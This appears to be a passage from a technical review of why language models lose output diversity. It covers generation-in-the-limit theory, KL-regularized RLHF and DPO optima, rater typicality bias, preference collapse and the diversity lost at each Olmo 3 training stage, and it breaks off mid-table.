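Theorists have asked whether a generator that learns only from examples can ever be both free of errors and fully varied. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, set the problem up as a game. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all the sentences a grammar allows. An adversary secretly picks one language from a possibly infinite list of candidates and reveals its strings one by one, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the learner tries to produce a new string in the language, but is never told whether it succeeded. It wins if, after some finite number of steps, every string it produces is new and valid.

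Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm wins this game for every countable list, meaning any list whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The result is surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that a learner in the same position usually cannot work out which language it is seeing. A learner can therefore produce valid sentences in a language without ever identifying it.

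For example, suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and the sets that start at 0, −1, −2 and so on and go up forever. The learner can always name a valid new number by choosing one larger than any it has seen, because every candidate that fits the examples contains it. But the learner never finds out whether the set has a lowest number. If the lowest it has seen is −5, the set may start there or may go down forever. A learner that includes −6 risks an error, and one that never goes below what it has seen may leave out infinitely many valid numbers.

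The general algorithm has a similar weakness. At first it produces some invalid strings, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare to hallucination. Later it draws only from smaller and smaller parts of the language, which they compare to mode collapse. They left open whether every winning method must lose breadth this way.

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) replaced the adversary with random samples and defined two goals. A generator is consistent if, as its training data grows, the chance that it can produce anything invalid (or merely repeat its training data) falls to zero. It has breadth if the chance that it can produce every valid string it has not yet seen rises to one. They showed that for any list on which Gold and Angluin's learner fails, which includes most interesting lists, no generator in a very large class can achieve both. The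 class includes every system that writes one token at a time, so it covers today's language models.

The proof works by contradiction. If a generator's range of possible outputs eventually matched the language exactly, a learner could compare that range with each candidate and so identify the language, which Gold and Angluin had shown to be impossible. In the example with whole numbers, an adversary can reveal the numbers from 0 upwards until the generator's range is exactly the set starting at 0, then reveal −1 and continue until the range starts at −1, and so on forever. Every whole number eventually appears, so the true set has no smallest number, but the generator's range has wrongly had one infinitely many times.

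The problem becomes easy again if the generator gives up breadth. Kalavasis and colleagues found that the chance of error can then fall exponentially with the number of samples. Relaxing breadth slightly does not help much. A generator that may omit a finite number of valid strings still fails on the same lists, provided that the set of strings it can produce eventually stops changing.

The learner can overcome this obstacle if it also sees negative examples, which are strings labelled as not in the language. It can then go through the list in order and keep the first candidate that fits all the labels so far. Every wrong candidate differs from the true language somewhere, so some label eventually rules it out, and the learner settles on the right one. With the whole numbers, a single label marking −6 as outside the set would show that the set stops at −5. Gold proved that such labels make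 identification possible for any countable list, and Kalavasis and colleagues turned this into a method for generating with both consistency and breadth. They suggest that human feedback during post-training could serve as the negative examples, reducing hallucination while limiting mode collapse.

These results have little bearing on the narrowing that researchers have measured in real models. Breadth in the theorem depends on which answers are possible, not on how often they occur. A model that suggested risotto and curry once each in a million requests, and soup the rest of the time, would have full breadth over the three dishes, but users would call it collapsed. A language model also normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so unless a sampling rule cuts off unlikely tokens, it can in principle produce any text, true or false. By the theorem's definitions, such a model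 has breadth but lacks consistency, both before and after post-training.

The timing does not fit the theorem either. The theorem describes a learner with only positive examples, which is roughly the position of a base model, but Springer and colleagues found the narrower stories after post-training, which can supply negative feedback. Post-training may still narrow output because rankings are not the labels that the theory assumes. A rater who ranks a good risotto recipe below a good soup recipe has not marked the risotto recipe as invalid, but the reward model still learns to score it lower.

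A chatbot doesn't need to be able to produce every valid answer. Kalavasis and colleagues point to later work by Kleinberg and Wei, who designed an algorithm that eventually makes no errors and still covers a substantial part of the language. The theory rules out both avoiding errors and covering the whole language when a model learns from positive examples alone, but a reliable model can still give a variety of good answers.

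### When sameness is what the user wants

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin et al., 2025) sorts requests into eight types according to what should differ between two answers.

| Type of request | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
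| Random choice | The roll of a die | The outcome |
| Problem with a checkable solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method, not the result |
| Open design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The solution |
| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The facts emphasized |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Plot, tone, form and so on |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The point of view |

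Most people seem to apply standards like these without being told to. Jain and colleagues had 22 people judge whether pairs of answers were meaningfully different. Half followed the definition for the type of request, and half used their own sense of what a user would notice. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90.

Encouraging variety on every prompt introduces errors. The researchers collected five answers to each of 344 prompts. On questions with one correct answer, higher temperatures and general instructions to vary the response produced about two distinct answers on average, so at least one was wrong. When the instructions suited the type of prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave one answer to these questions and more varied answers to open-ended ones.

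Jain and colleagues argue that the trade-off between variety and quality may partly result from how the two are measured. When they measured variety by vocabulary and quality with a general reward model, GPT-4o's more varied answers scored much worse. When they used measures designed for each type of request, the drop in quality was negligible. This is useful evidence that the two aims are compatible, but the study's design weakens it. The prompts told the models to vary the same features that the judge models then counted, and the judges graded quality on a five-point scale, which could easily miss a small loss. The trade-off was also more noticeable in the open-weight models, which identified the type of request correctly only about half the time.

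Dhingra groups the purposes of a request into four "normative contexts", each with its own standard for a good answer. Variation is usually a fault when the aim is factual accuracy or safety, but too little variation is a fault when the aim is to help with open-ended work or to represent people fairly. For example, a company may treat it as a breach of its rules if its support chatbot answers the same question in two different ways. A model that writes stories, however, leaves people out if every doctor or engineer comes from the majority group. Even factual questions sometimes need more than one answer. The answer to who was US president in 2025 should include both Joe Biden, who left office on January 20, and Donald Trump.

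Developers usually train one model for all of these purposes. Dhingra argues that accuracy and safety both favour sameness and that developers pursue them together, so the aims that need variety suffer. The argument is based on a review of other people's studies rather than an experiment, but it fits the example of the three dinners. A score that grades each answer separately drops as soon as the model gets a capital city wrong, but doesn't change when the curry disappears from the model's suggestions.

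### Why laboratories tolerate narrow models

In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, called models' outputs "silently collapsed", meaning that each one looks fine, but people only see how alike they are if they ask many times. As an example, he said ChatGPT knows "like three jokes".

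Karpathy suggested that most of the tasks people want from models don't require diversity. He also said that variety is harder to evaluate and might not provide most of the commercial value. Patel added that reinforcement learning penalizes creative answers, and Karpathy agreed. Karpathy presented this as a likely explanation and did not claim to know how the laboratories had made their decisions.

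Whether Karpathy is right about the tasks depends on whether they require variety or only allow it. About 70% of the short requests that Jiang and colleagues started with allowed many good answers, but a person who wants one dinner idea may be happy with soup. The loss of variety matters when the same person also wants an idea for tomorrow, or when thousands of people ask for help with the same kind of essay. Karpathy himself said that collapsed models are probably bad for writing.

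Karpathy also pointed out that the loss of diversity affects the laboratories themselves, because they want to train new models on text that existing models have written. Unlike a lay user, a laboratory doing this draws a very large number of answers and needs them to differ. If a model writes ten reflections on the same book chapter, he said, they all come out the same, and a model that trains on too much of its own output gets worse. Mode collapse in one model can therefore contribute to model collapse in its successors.

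"Possibly the labs should try harder," he said. He mentioned the option of rewarding a model during training for spreading its probability over more answers. He had not run the experiments, and he expected the reward to need careful control, because a model that spread its probability too widely could drift into very rare words or make up its own language.

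## Why does the training objective favour a few answers?

In the dinner example, maximising only the score would produce a model that always suggests soup. Developers who use RLHF normally add a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the version that entered this stage of training. The penalty keeps the text fluent and makes it harder for the model to exploit flaws in the reward model. It might also preserve the reference model's variety, and a short calculation shows how much variety remains in a model that achieves the best possible score.

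### The best possible model

Take a single prompt, and let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the trained model gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the reference model's probability and $R(y)$ the reward. Training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

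The KL divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. Putting everything under one average gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y) - \log\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}\right)\right]$$

The quantities $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$ do not add up to 1, but dividing them by their sum $Z$ turns them into a probability distribution, $\pi^*$. The objective then becomes

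$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$$

Only the first term depends on the trained model. It is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best possible model is therefore

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Researchers had known this formula for several years when GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used it to ask whether the best possible model gives varied answers at all. They compared the probabilities of two answers, $a$ and $b$. The sum $Z$ cancels, which leaves

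$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\, \exp\left(\frac{R(a) - R(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

### Small differences in reward

If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, their relative likelihood depends only on the exponential. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that value, a reward difference of 0.01 makes the higher-reward answer $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. A difference of 0.1 makes it more than $10^{43}$ times as likely.

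The table applies the formula to the four dinners. The reference model suggests each dinner a quarter of the time, and the rewards are 1.01 for soup, 1 each for risotto and curry, and 0 for the chicken pie.

| β | Soup | Risotto | Curry | Chicken pie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9% | 29.6% | 29.6% | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 35.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% | practically 0 |
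| 0.001 | 99.99% | 0.005% | 0.005% | practically 0 |

At β = 0.1, the model is almost perfectly reliable and still suggests all three good dishes about equally often. Lowering β further hardly affects reliability, but the model stops suggesting the risotto and the curry. The middle setting works because the reward for being vegetarian is 100 times as large as soup's advantage over the other good dishes. Real rewards rarely separate important differences from trivial ones so clearly. A difference of 0.01 may reflect a real flaw in one answer and a rater's arbitrary preference in another, yet a developer uses the same β for many kinds of request.

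*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. This is mathematically correct, but that probability can still be tiny. At β = 0.001, users would get the risotto about once in 22,000 requests.

The answer with the higher reward may be less likely under the reference model. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 1.7%, and another has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of about 0.26%. The optimal model gives them equal probability at β ≈ 0.13. At a higher β, it favours the first answer, but never by more than the reference model's ratio of 6.7 to 1. As β falls below 0.13, it favours the second answer by a ratio that grows without limit and reaches about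 ten billion to one at β = 0.01.

### Equal rewards

In RLVR, all correct answers usually earn the same reward. The exponential is then 1 for any two correct answers, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the best possible model as in the reference model, whatever the value of β.

Suppose the reference model solves a geometry problem with algebra 30% of the time, solves it with a diagram 2% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. With a small β, the best possible model is always right, using algebra in 94% of its answers and a diagram in 6%. The ratio between them is still 15 to 1, and GX-Chen and colleagues point out that no choice of β will make the diagram method as common as algebra.

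They count this as another way in which the objective is "designed" to collapse, but only errors have been lost. The correct solutions are exactly as varied as before, and the diagram has become three times as common overall. If RLVR makes a model's correct answers less varied than its reference model's, the cause must be something other than the optimum, such as the path training takes towards it.

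### Why forward KL is no cure

The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's answers. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over the reference model's answers instead, so it is large when the trained model drops any of them. Many researchers have therefore expected it to preserve variety.

This intuition comes from fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, and minimising forward KL stretches it over both. GX-Chen and colleagues object that this happens only because a bell curve cannot have two peaks. A language model's distribution can have many, so the model could learn to match a target with several peaks using either kind of KL.

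Swapping the penalty also changes the target. With forward KL, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Two answers with equal rewards again keep the reference model's ratio. When rewards differ, the higher one still wins, though no longer exponentially. For the four dinners, forward KL gives soup 95% at β = 0.001, compared with 99.99% for reverse KL. At β = 0.01, however, it gives soup 64%, compared with 58%. The same β does not mean the same strength under the two penalties, but the example shows that forward KL isn't automatically the more varied choice.

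*Beyond Mode Collapse*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, does blame reverse KL, arguing that training reinforces the first high-scoring answer it finds instead of maintaining several. This is compatible with the diagnosis by GX-Chen and colleagues because it concerns how training approaches the optimum. They show that ordinary training moves the model towards $\pi^*$ by reducing a reverse KL divergence, and a model that learns only from its own samples may never try the other good answers. The remedy in *Beyond Mode Collapse* uses forward KL, but it also builds a new target.

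### Raters who prefer the familiar

If human raters slightly prefer some of several equally good answers, the exponential will magnify that preference. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour familiar text. They cite psychological research in which people liked things more after repeated exposure, and took text that was easy to process to be truer and better. The researchers measure familiarity by the log-probability that a base model gives to an answer, and write the reward as

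$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the typicality bias. Substituting this reward into the formula for the best possible model gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and raising the probabilities to that power shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones.

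Suppose a base model produces three equally good jokes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and γ is 3, as when α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. The cubes of these probabilities are 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001. Dividing each by their sum gives 88.5%, 11.1% and 0.4%, so the effective number of jokes falls from 2.45 to 1.45. The same exponent would turn the 15-to-1 ratio between two solution methods into 3,375 to 1. RLVR has no raters to introduce a typicality bias, so this bias cannot explain a loss of variety there.

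The derivation uses the same model as the reference and to measure familiarity. In RLHF, the reference is usually a model that has already been through SFT. If familiarity is measured with the base model, familiar answers still gain probability, but the increase no longer comes from raising the reference probabilities to the power γ. Training instead multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the base model's.

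### Testing for typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset in which people scored answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. Within these pairs, people tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with those from another base model, GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in probability raised the odds of the higher helpfulness rating by 42–47%.

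In a cruder test, the researchers ran five smaller base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability about 54–62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This test did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 rather than people had judged one of the datasets.

The main test treats equally correct answers as equally good, which they may not be. In *HelpSteer*'s analysis, each of the other four scores contributed significantly to rated helpfulness. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes a successor dataset, reports that helpfulness in the original data had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness and 0.63 with coherence. If one of two correct answers is muddled, a base model will probably assign it a lower probability, and a rater will have good reason to mark it down. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text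 sampled to be improbable is often defective. Part of the measured α may therefore reflect a reasonable preference for clear writing. Most *HelpSteer* answers were fairly coherent, with a mean score of 3.30, so this may not account for the whole effect. A stricter test could use the same dataset but compare only answers that also have equal scores for coherence, complexity and verbosity.

The estimates also cannot be used directly in the formula for γ, because the formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer and the test used the average per token. For answers of 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 estimated from the per-token average corresponds to about 0.003 on the formula's scale. γ would then be only about 1.03 at β = 0.1, but nearly 4 at β = 0.001. The test is good evidence that raters prefer probable text, but it does not show how much variety this preference removes.

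More data of the same kind would not remove the bias. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) observes, a reward model that captured people's preferences perfectly would capture this bias too. Replacing people with model judges may not help either. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites earlier work in which model judges favoured text they found easy to predict, whoever had written it. Its own results are a little more encouraging, because post-training made models' writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing when judging.

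### Preference collapse

Raters may also disagree because they want different things. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a language model suggesting a drink. Suppose 51% of people prefer an answer that recommends coffee and 49% prefer one that recommends tea. The usual model of preferences, also used to train InstructGPT's reward model, converts this split into a reward difference of $\log(51/49)$, or about 0.04. Without a penalty, the language model that earns the most reward always recommends coffee.

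With a KL penalty, the outcome depends on β and on the reference model. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, the trained model recommends coffee 51% of the time at β = 1, which is exactly the share of people who prefer it. The figure rises to 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. If the reference model instead recommends tea 90% of the time, then even at β = 1 the trained model still recommends tea about 90% of the time, although most people prefer coffee.

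In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the model almost entirely ignores a minority's preferences. A perfect reward model would not prevent this, because the distortion comes from the objective. They also show that the distortion persists when KL is replaced with other divergences from the same broad family. Stopping training early softens the effect, but the target remains distorted.

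To show that such lopsided reference models exist, the researchers drew pairs of answers from two older models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model often assigned nearly all of a pair's combined probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. This is weak evidence that minority views disappear, because the probability of a text shrinks with every token. As the researchers suggest, a short answer can therefore be thousands of times as likely as a long one. A model might recommend coffee and tea equally often and still be far more likely to produce a particular short recommendation of coffee than a particular long recommendation of tea, because it can phrase the long one in many more ways.

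Preference collapse also isn't always bad for a user who takes the first answer. Suppose 90% of people want coffee and 10% want tea. A model that always recommends coffee satisfies 90% of them, while one that recommends each drink in proportion to its popularity satisfies only 82%, because it sometimes offers tea to coffee drinkers. Matching the public's preferences matters more when the aim is to represent people's opinions fairly or to find out what a population wants, the uses Xiao and colleagues have in mind.

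### Why DPO has the same optimum

DPO has no separate reward model, but the method comes from the same formula. Solving it for the reward gives

$$R(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Any model that can give the same answers as the reference model is therefore the best possible model for some reward. DPO looks for the model whose implied rewards best predict the raters' choices. When it compares a preferred answer $y_w$ with a rejected answer $y_l$, the unknown $Z$ cancels, and the quantity to minimise is

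$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

With unlimited comparisons and perfect training, DPO and RLHF produce the same model. Both therefore amplify small differences in preference exponentially, and typicality bias sharpens their output distributions by the same exponent, γ.

Limited data can make DPO favour one answer more strongly. If a dataset contains only one judgement of a pair, the preferred answer has a 100% win rate, even if a larger group of raters would have split 51 to 49. The loss for that pair then keeps falling as the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's grows, so no finite ratio minimises it at any β. Training on similar pairs may limit the ratio, and stopping training early also limits it.

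### The drift during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a model can drift towards one outcome even when several earn the same reward. They reduce the problem to a model that chooses among a few outcomes and has an adjustable score for each. The advantage of outcome $i$, written $a_i$, is its reward minus the model's current average reward. Training raises the score of an outcome at the rate $p_i a_i$, where $p_i$ is its current probability, so

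$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

The probability appears because the model learns from the answers it samples, and it samples common answers more often. Suppose soup and risotto both earn a reward of 1. As long as the model sometimes makes a suggestion that earns 0, both dishes have the same positive advantage, but the more common dish gets more reinforcement and becomes even more likely relative to the other.

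The next table applies this equation to a model that starts with soup at 40%, risotto at 20% and chicken pie at 40%, and is trained without a KL penalty.

| Errors (chicken pie) | Soup | Risotto | Ratio of soup to risotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| 8% | 72% | 20% | 3.5 |
| 1% | 88% | 11% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 4% | 23 |

Removing only the chicken pie would have kept the ratio at 2. Instead, the model becomes less varied as it becomes more reliable, although nothing about the dishes requires it. Sinha and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the ratio grows exponentially. In this example, the growth slows because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks as errors become rare, but it would stop only if there were no errors left. Until then, each further tenfold cut in errors roughly triples the ratio.

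They tested the idea with a program that moves through a grid to one of two goals with equal rewards. There were 35 paths to goal A and 7 to goal B. They trained it with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task, and added a bonus for varied behaviour. The program found both goals early in training but eventually went to A almost every time. At the ideal optimum, a bonus of this kind would make the program take all 42 paths equally often, so it would still reach B one time in six. An idea that a language model can phrase in many ways may have a similar advantage over one with few phrasings.

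Sinha and colleagues also state that the equation holds with or without a KL penalty, as long as the objective remains the expected reward. But a KL penalty changes the objective. The penalised objective has a single optimum, at which equally good answers have the same relative probabilities as in the reference model, so training for long enough would reverse the drift. They accept elsewhere in the paper that a penalty opposes the collapse. With a β as low as 0.001, however, the penalty is so weak that training will probably end long before it has any effect.

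An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues supports this reading. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either. At the optimum, the model would have kept its original ratio of 1s to 2s. But in all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, it ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. The runs that settled on 2 are especially strong evidence, because the optimum never favours the answer that was originally less likely, while drift can lead to 2 if chance puts it ahead early in training.

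The effect was less dramatic when GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests from real user conversations, with a reward model scoring the responses. The average number of different answers per prompt was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO and 3.88 after a related method. These differences are well within the margin of error, though an embedding measure of semantic diversity fell by about an eighth. The runs may have been too short for the model to get close to its optimum.

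The formulas assume a fixed β, but developers sometimes adjust it during training. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first team to apply RLHF to language models chose a target for the KL divergence instead. An automatic controller raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. This limits the distance from the reference model but does not guarantee variety. A model that starts with four equally likely dinners can drop three of them with a KL divergence of only $\log 4$, or about 1.4 units.

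## Which training stages and data remove the variety?

The pull towards a few answers, described above, comes from training on rewards or preferences. But the model that popularized the term "mode collapse" for language models had not been trained with RLHF, and later evidence suggests that imitation training can narrow a model's outputs just as much.

### A dispute over two OpenAI models

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time, that there is no one answer, and many of its tokens had probabilities above 99%. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci chose fairly evenly, with a slight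 preference for 42. janus also rewrote some replies partway through and let text-davinci-002 continue. The continuation usually fitted the change and then drifted back to the same ending.

janus originally blamed RLHF in the essay's title, but added a correction after learning from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. This is a form of SFT, but because the samples were selected by rating, the effect of imitation can't be separated from that of preferences in this case. janus did have other evidence that RLHF can reduce variety, including an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. A team there had accidentally overtrained a model on a reward for positive sentiment, and its text ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt.

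*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), a reply by other researchers at Conjecture, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and found that the preference for 97 was gone. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model was not consistently less predictable than the two trained models. The researchers argued that the KL penalty should keep a model's output about as spread out as it was before RLHF, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. That argument holds only if β is large enough, and they acknowledged that heavily optimized RLHF models do become more predictable.

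Commenters objected to the researchers measuring variety by how predictable the next token was. A model that ends every story with a wedding may still have many words to choose from along the way. One commenter had found text-davinci-003's poems far more alike than those of text-davinci-002. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) later measured next-token variety and variety across whole outputs separately, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently.

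### Comparing SFT with RLHF

Outsiders could only guess how OpenAI had trained its models, but Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained their own for *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries, then applied RLHF with a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from each version.

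The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied in both wording and meaning than the SFT model's. A third measure of variety, based on how often sentences imply or contradict one another, showed no meaningful difference. The RLHF model's summaries were also better. With GPT-4 as judge, they beat the human-written summaries more often than the SFT model's did.

In another test, Kirk and colleagues left the SFT model unchanged and used the reward model only to pick the best of 16 summaries. Across different posts, the chosen summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries, while the RLHF model's were slightly less varied. So the reward model's preferences alone cannot explain why the RLHF model's summaries of different posts were more alike.

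Raising β lowered quality, as expected, but it also lowered variety. This is puzzling because a large enough β should keep the model close to the SFT version, which was more varied. Training had probably not reached the optimum that the formula describes.

The experiment did not measure the base model's variety, so it cannot show whether SFT had already removed some. Slides by Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell for *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* nevertheless cite it as evidence that the loss "does not occur for SFT models". Even if SFT removed little variety here, the result may not apply to modern assistants, because the example summaries came from many different people, which is unusual for an assistant's training data.

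Kirk and colleagues also compared SFT and RLHF models that follow general instructions, and found no meaningful difference in variety. They suspected this was because their measures suit short texts. Another possible explanation is that the SFT examples for these models had all come from text-davinci-003. If imitating a single model had already made the answers alike, RLHF would have had little variety left to remove.

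### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues tested this kind of explanation in April 2026 with 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters. One was the base model, and the other 12 belonged to three training lines:

- Think learned to write out its reasoning from examples by two "teacher" models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then went through DPO and RLVR.
- Instruct went through the same kinds of training, but its 2.2 million SFT examples contained no written reasoning and came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
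- RL-Zero, which skips SFT and DPO, consists of six models trained with rewards for maths, code, following instructions or a mixture of tasks.

The 15 tasks included summaries, maths, code, stories and questions about contested topics. For most tasks, the researchers used 500 prompts and drew 16 answers to each at temperature 0.6. The table shows how much semantic diversity each stage removed or added, averaged over the tasks. Semantic diversity is measured by mean embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's.

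| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Lowering the base model's temperature from the recommended 1 to 0.6 reduced its diversity by only about 11%, so temperature does not explain losses of this size.

The figure for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because most of these models had barely improved. They solved 50–61% of the GSM8K maths problems on a single attempt, close to the base model's 56% and far below Think's score. A judge model also rated their stories about as good as the base model's. The exception was a version trained for longer on code. Its single-attempt success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 1.6% to 66.5% with no loss in the overall variety of its programs,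 although its correct programs were more alike than the base model's.

Reinforcement learning clearly reduced variety in some cases. On GSM8K, the last stage of Instruct's training removed 37% of the base model's diversity. The RL-Zero model trained on mixed tasks lost about half its mean distance on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, although its effective number of answers fell only from 2.2 to 2.0.

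### Why the choice of teachers could matter

SFT has no built-in preference for a single best answer. If $q(y)$ is the share of example answers to a request that are $y$, SFT minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[-\log \pi(y)] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on the examples, so the best possible model has $\pi = q$ and is exactly as varied as its examples. Suppose two teachers supply equal numbers of dinner suggestions, and one suggests soup 90% of the time and the other 80%. The best possible model will then suggest soup 85% of the time, however varied its suggestions were before training.

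According to Karouzos and colleagues, Think lost variety early because it learned to stay within the narrow range of answers given by two similar teachers. Instruct learned from more sources and kept more variety until DPO, which then had more to remove. The researchers advise developers who value variety to draw SFT examples from several models with different training.

Adding teachers will help only if they give different answers, and Jiang found that models from different companies often give similar ones. Instruct learned from more sources than Think but ended up with no more variety, keeping 34% of the base model's diversity while Think kept 38%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affected when and how sharply the variety fell, but not the level it finally reached.

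### Problems with the comparison

Instruct's developers started from Think after SFT, not from the base model, and trained it on the new examples. Think had already lost 62% of the diversity by then. Instruct's own SFT restored some of it, so the 38% in the table is the loss that remained.

This makes the two lines harder to compare, but it is also the best evidence that data matters, because the same method reduced variety with one set of examples and increased it with another. However, the two sets differed in many ways besides the number of teachers. Instruct's examples had different requests, left out the reasoning and included the use of software tools. Nobody trained two copies of a model on the same requests, one with answers from two teachers and the other with answers from ten, so Karouzos and colleagues say that the loss "co-varies" with the data.

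Some of the restored variety was also of little use. On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, Instruct's SFT nearly tripled the mean distance between summaries, from 0.08 to 0.22, but the share of summaries that a judge model preferred to the reference summary fell from 97% to 20%. DPO then raised that share to 95% and cut the distance back to 0.08. On Reddit posts, however, the same SFT stage made the summaries both better and more varied.

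The losses also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the losses for six tasks, again as percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Task | Think, SFT | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/*Daily Mail*) | −70 | −20 | −53 |
| Algebra problems | −63 | −10 | −42 |
| Questions that invite common errors (TruthfulQA) | −66 | −8 | −48 |
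| Short stories (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −49 | −9 |
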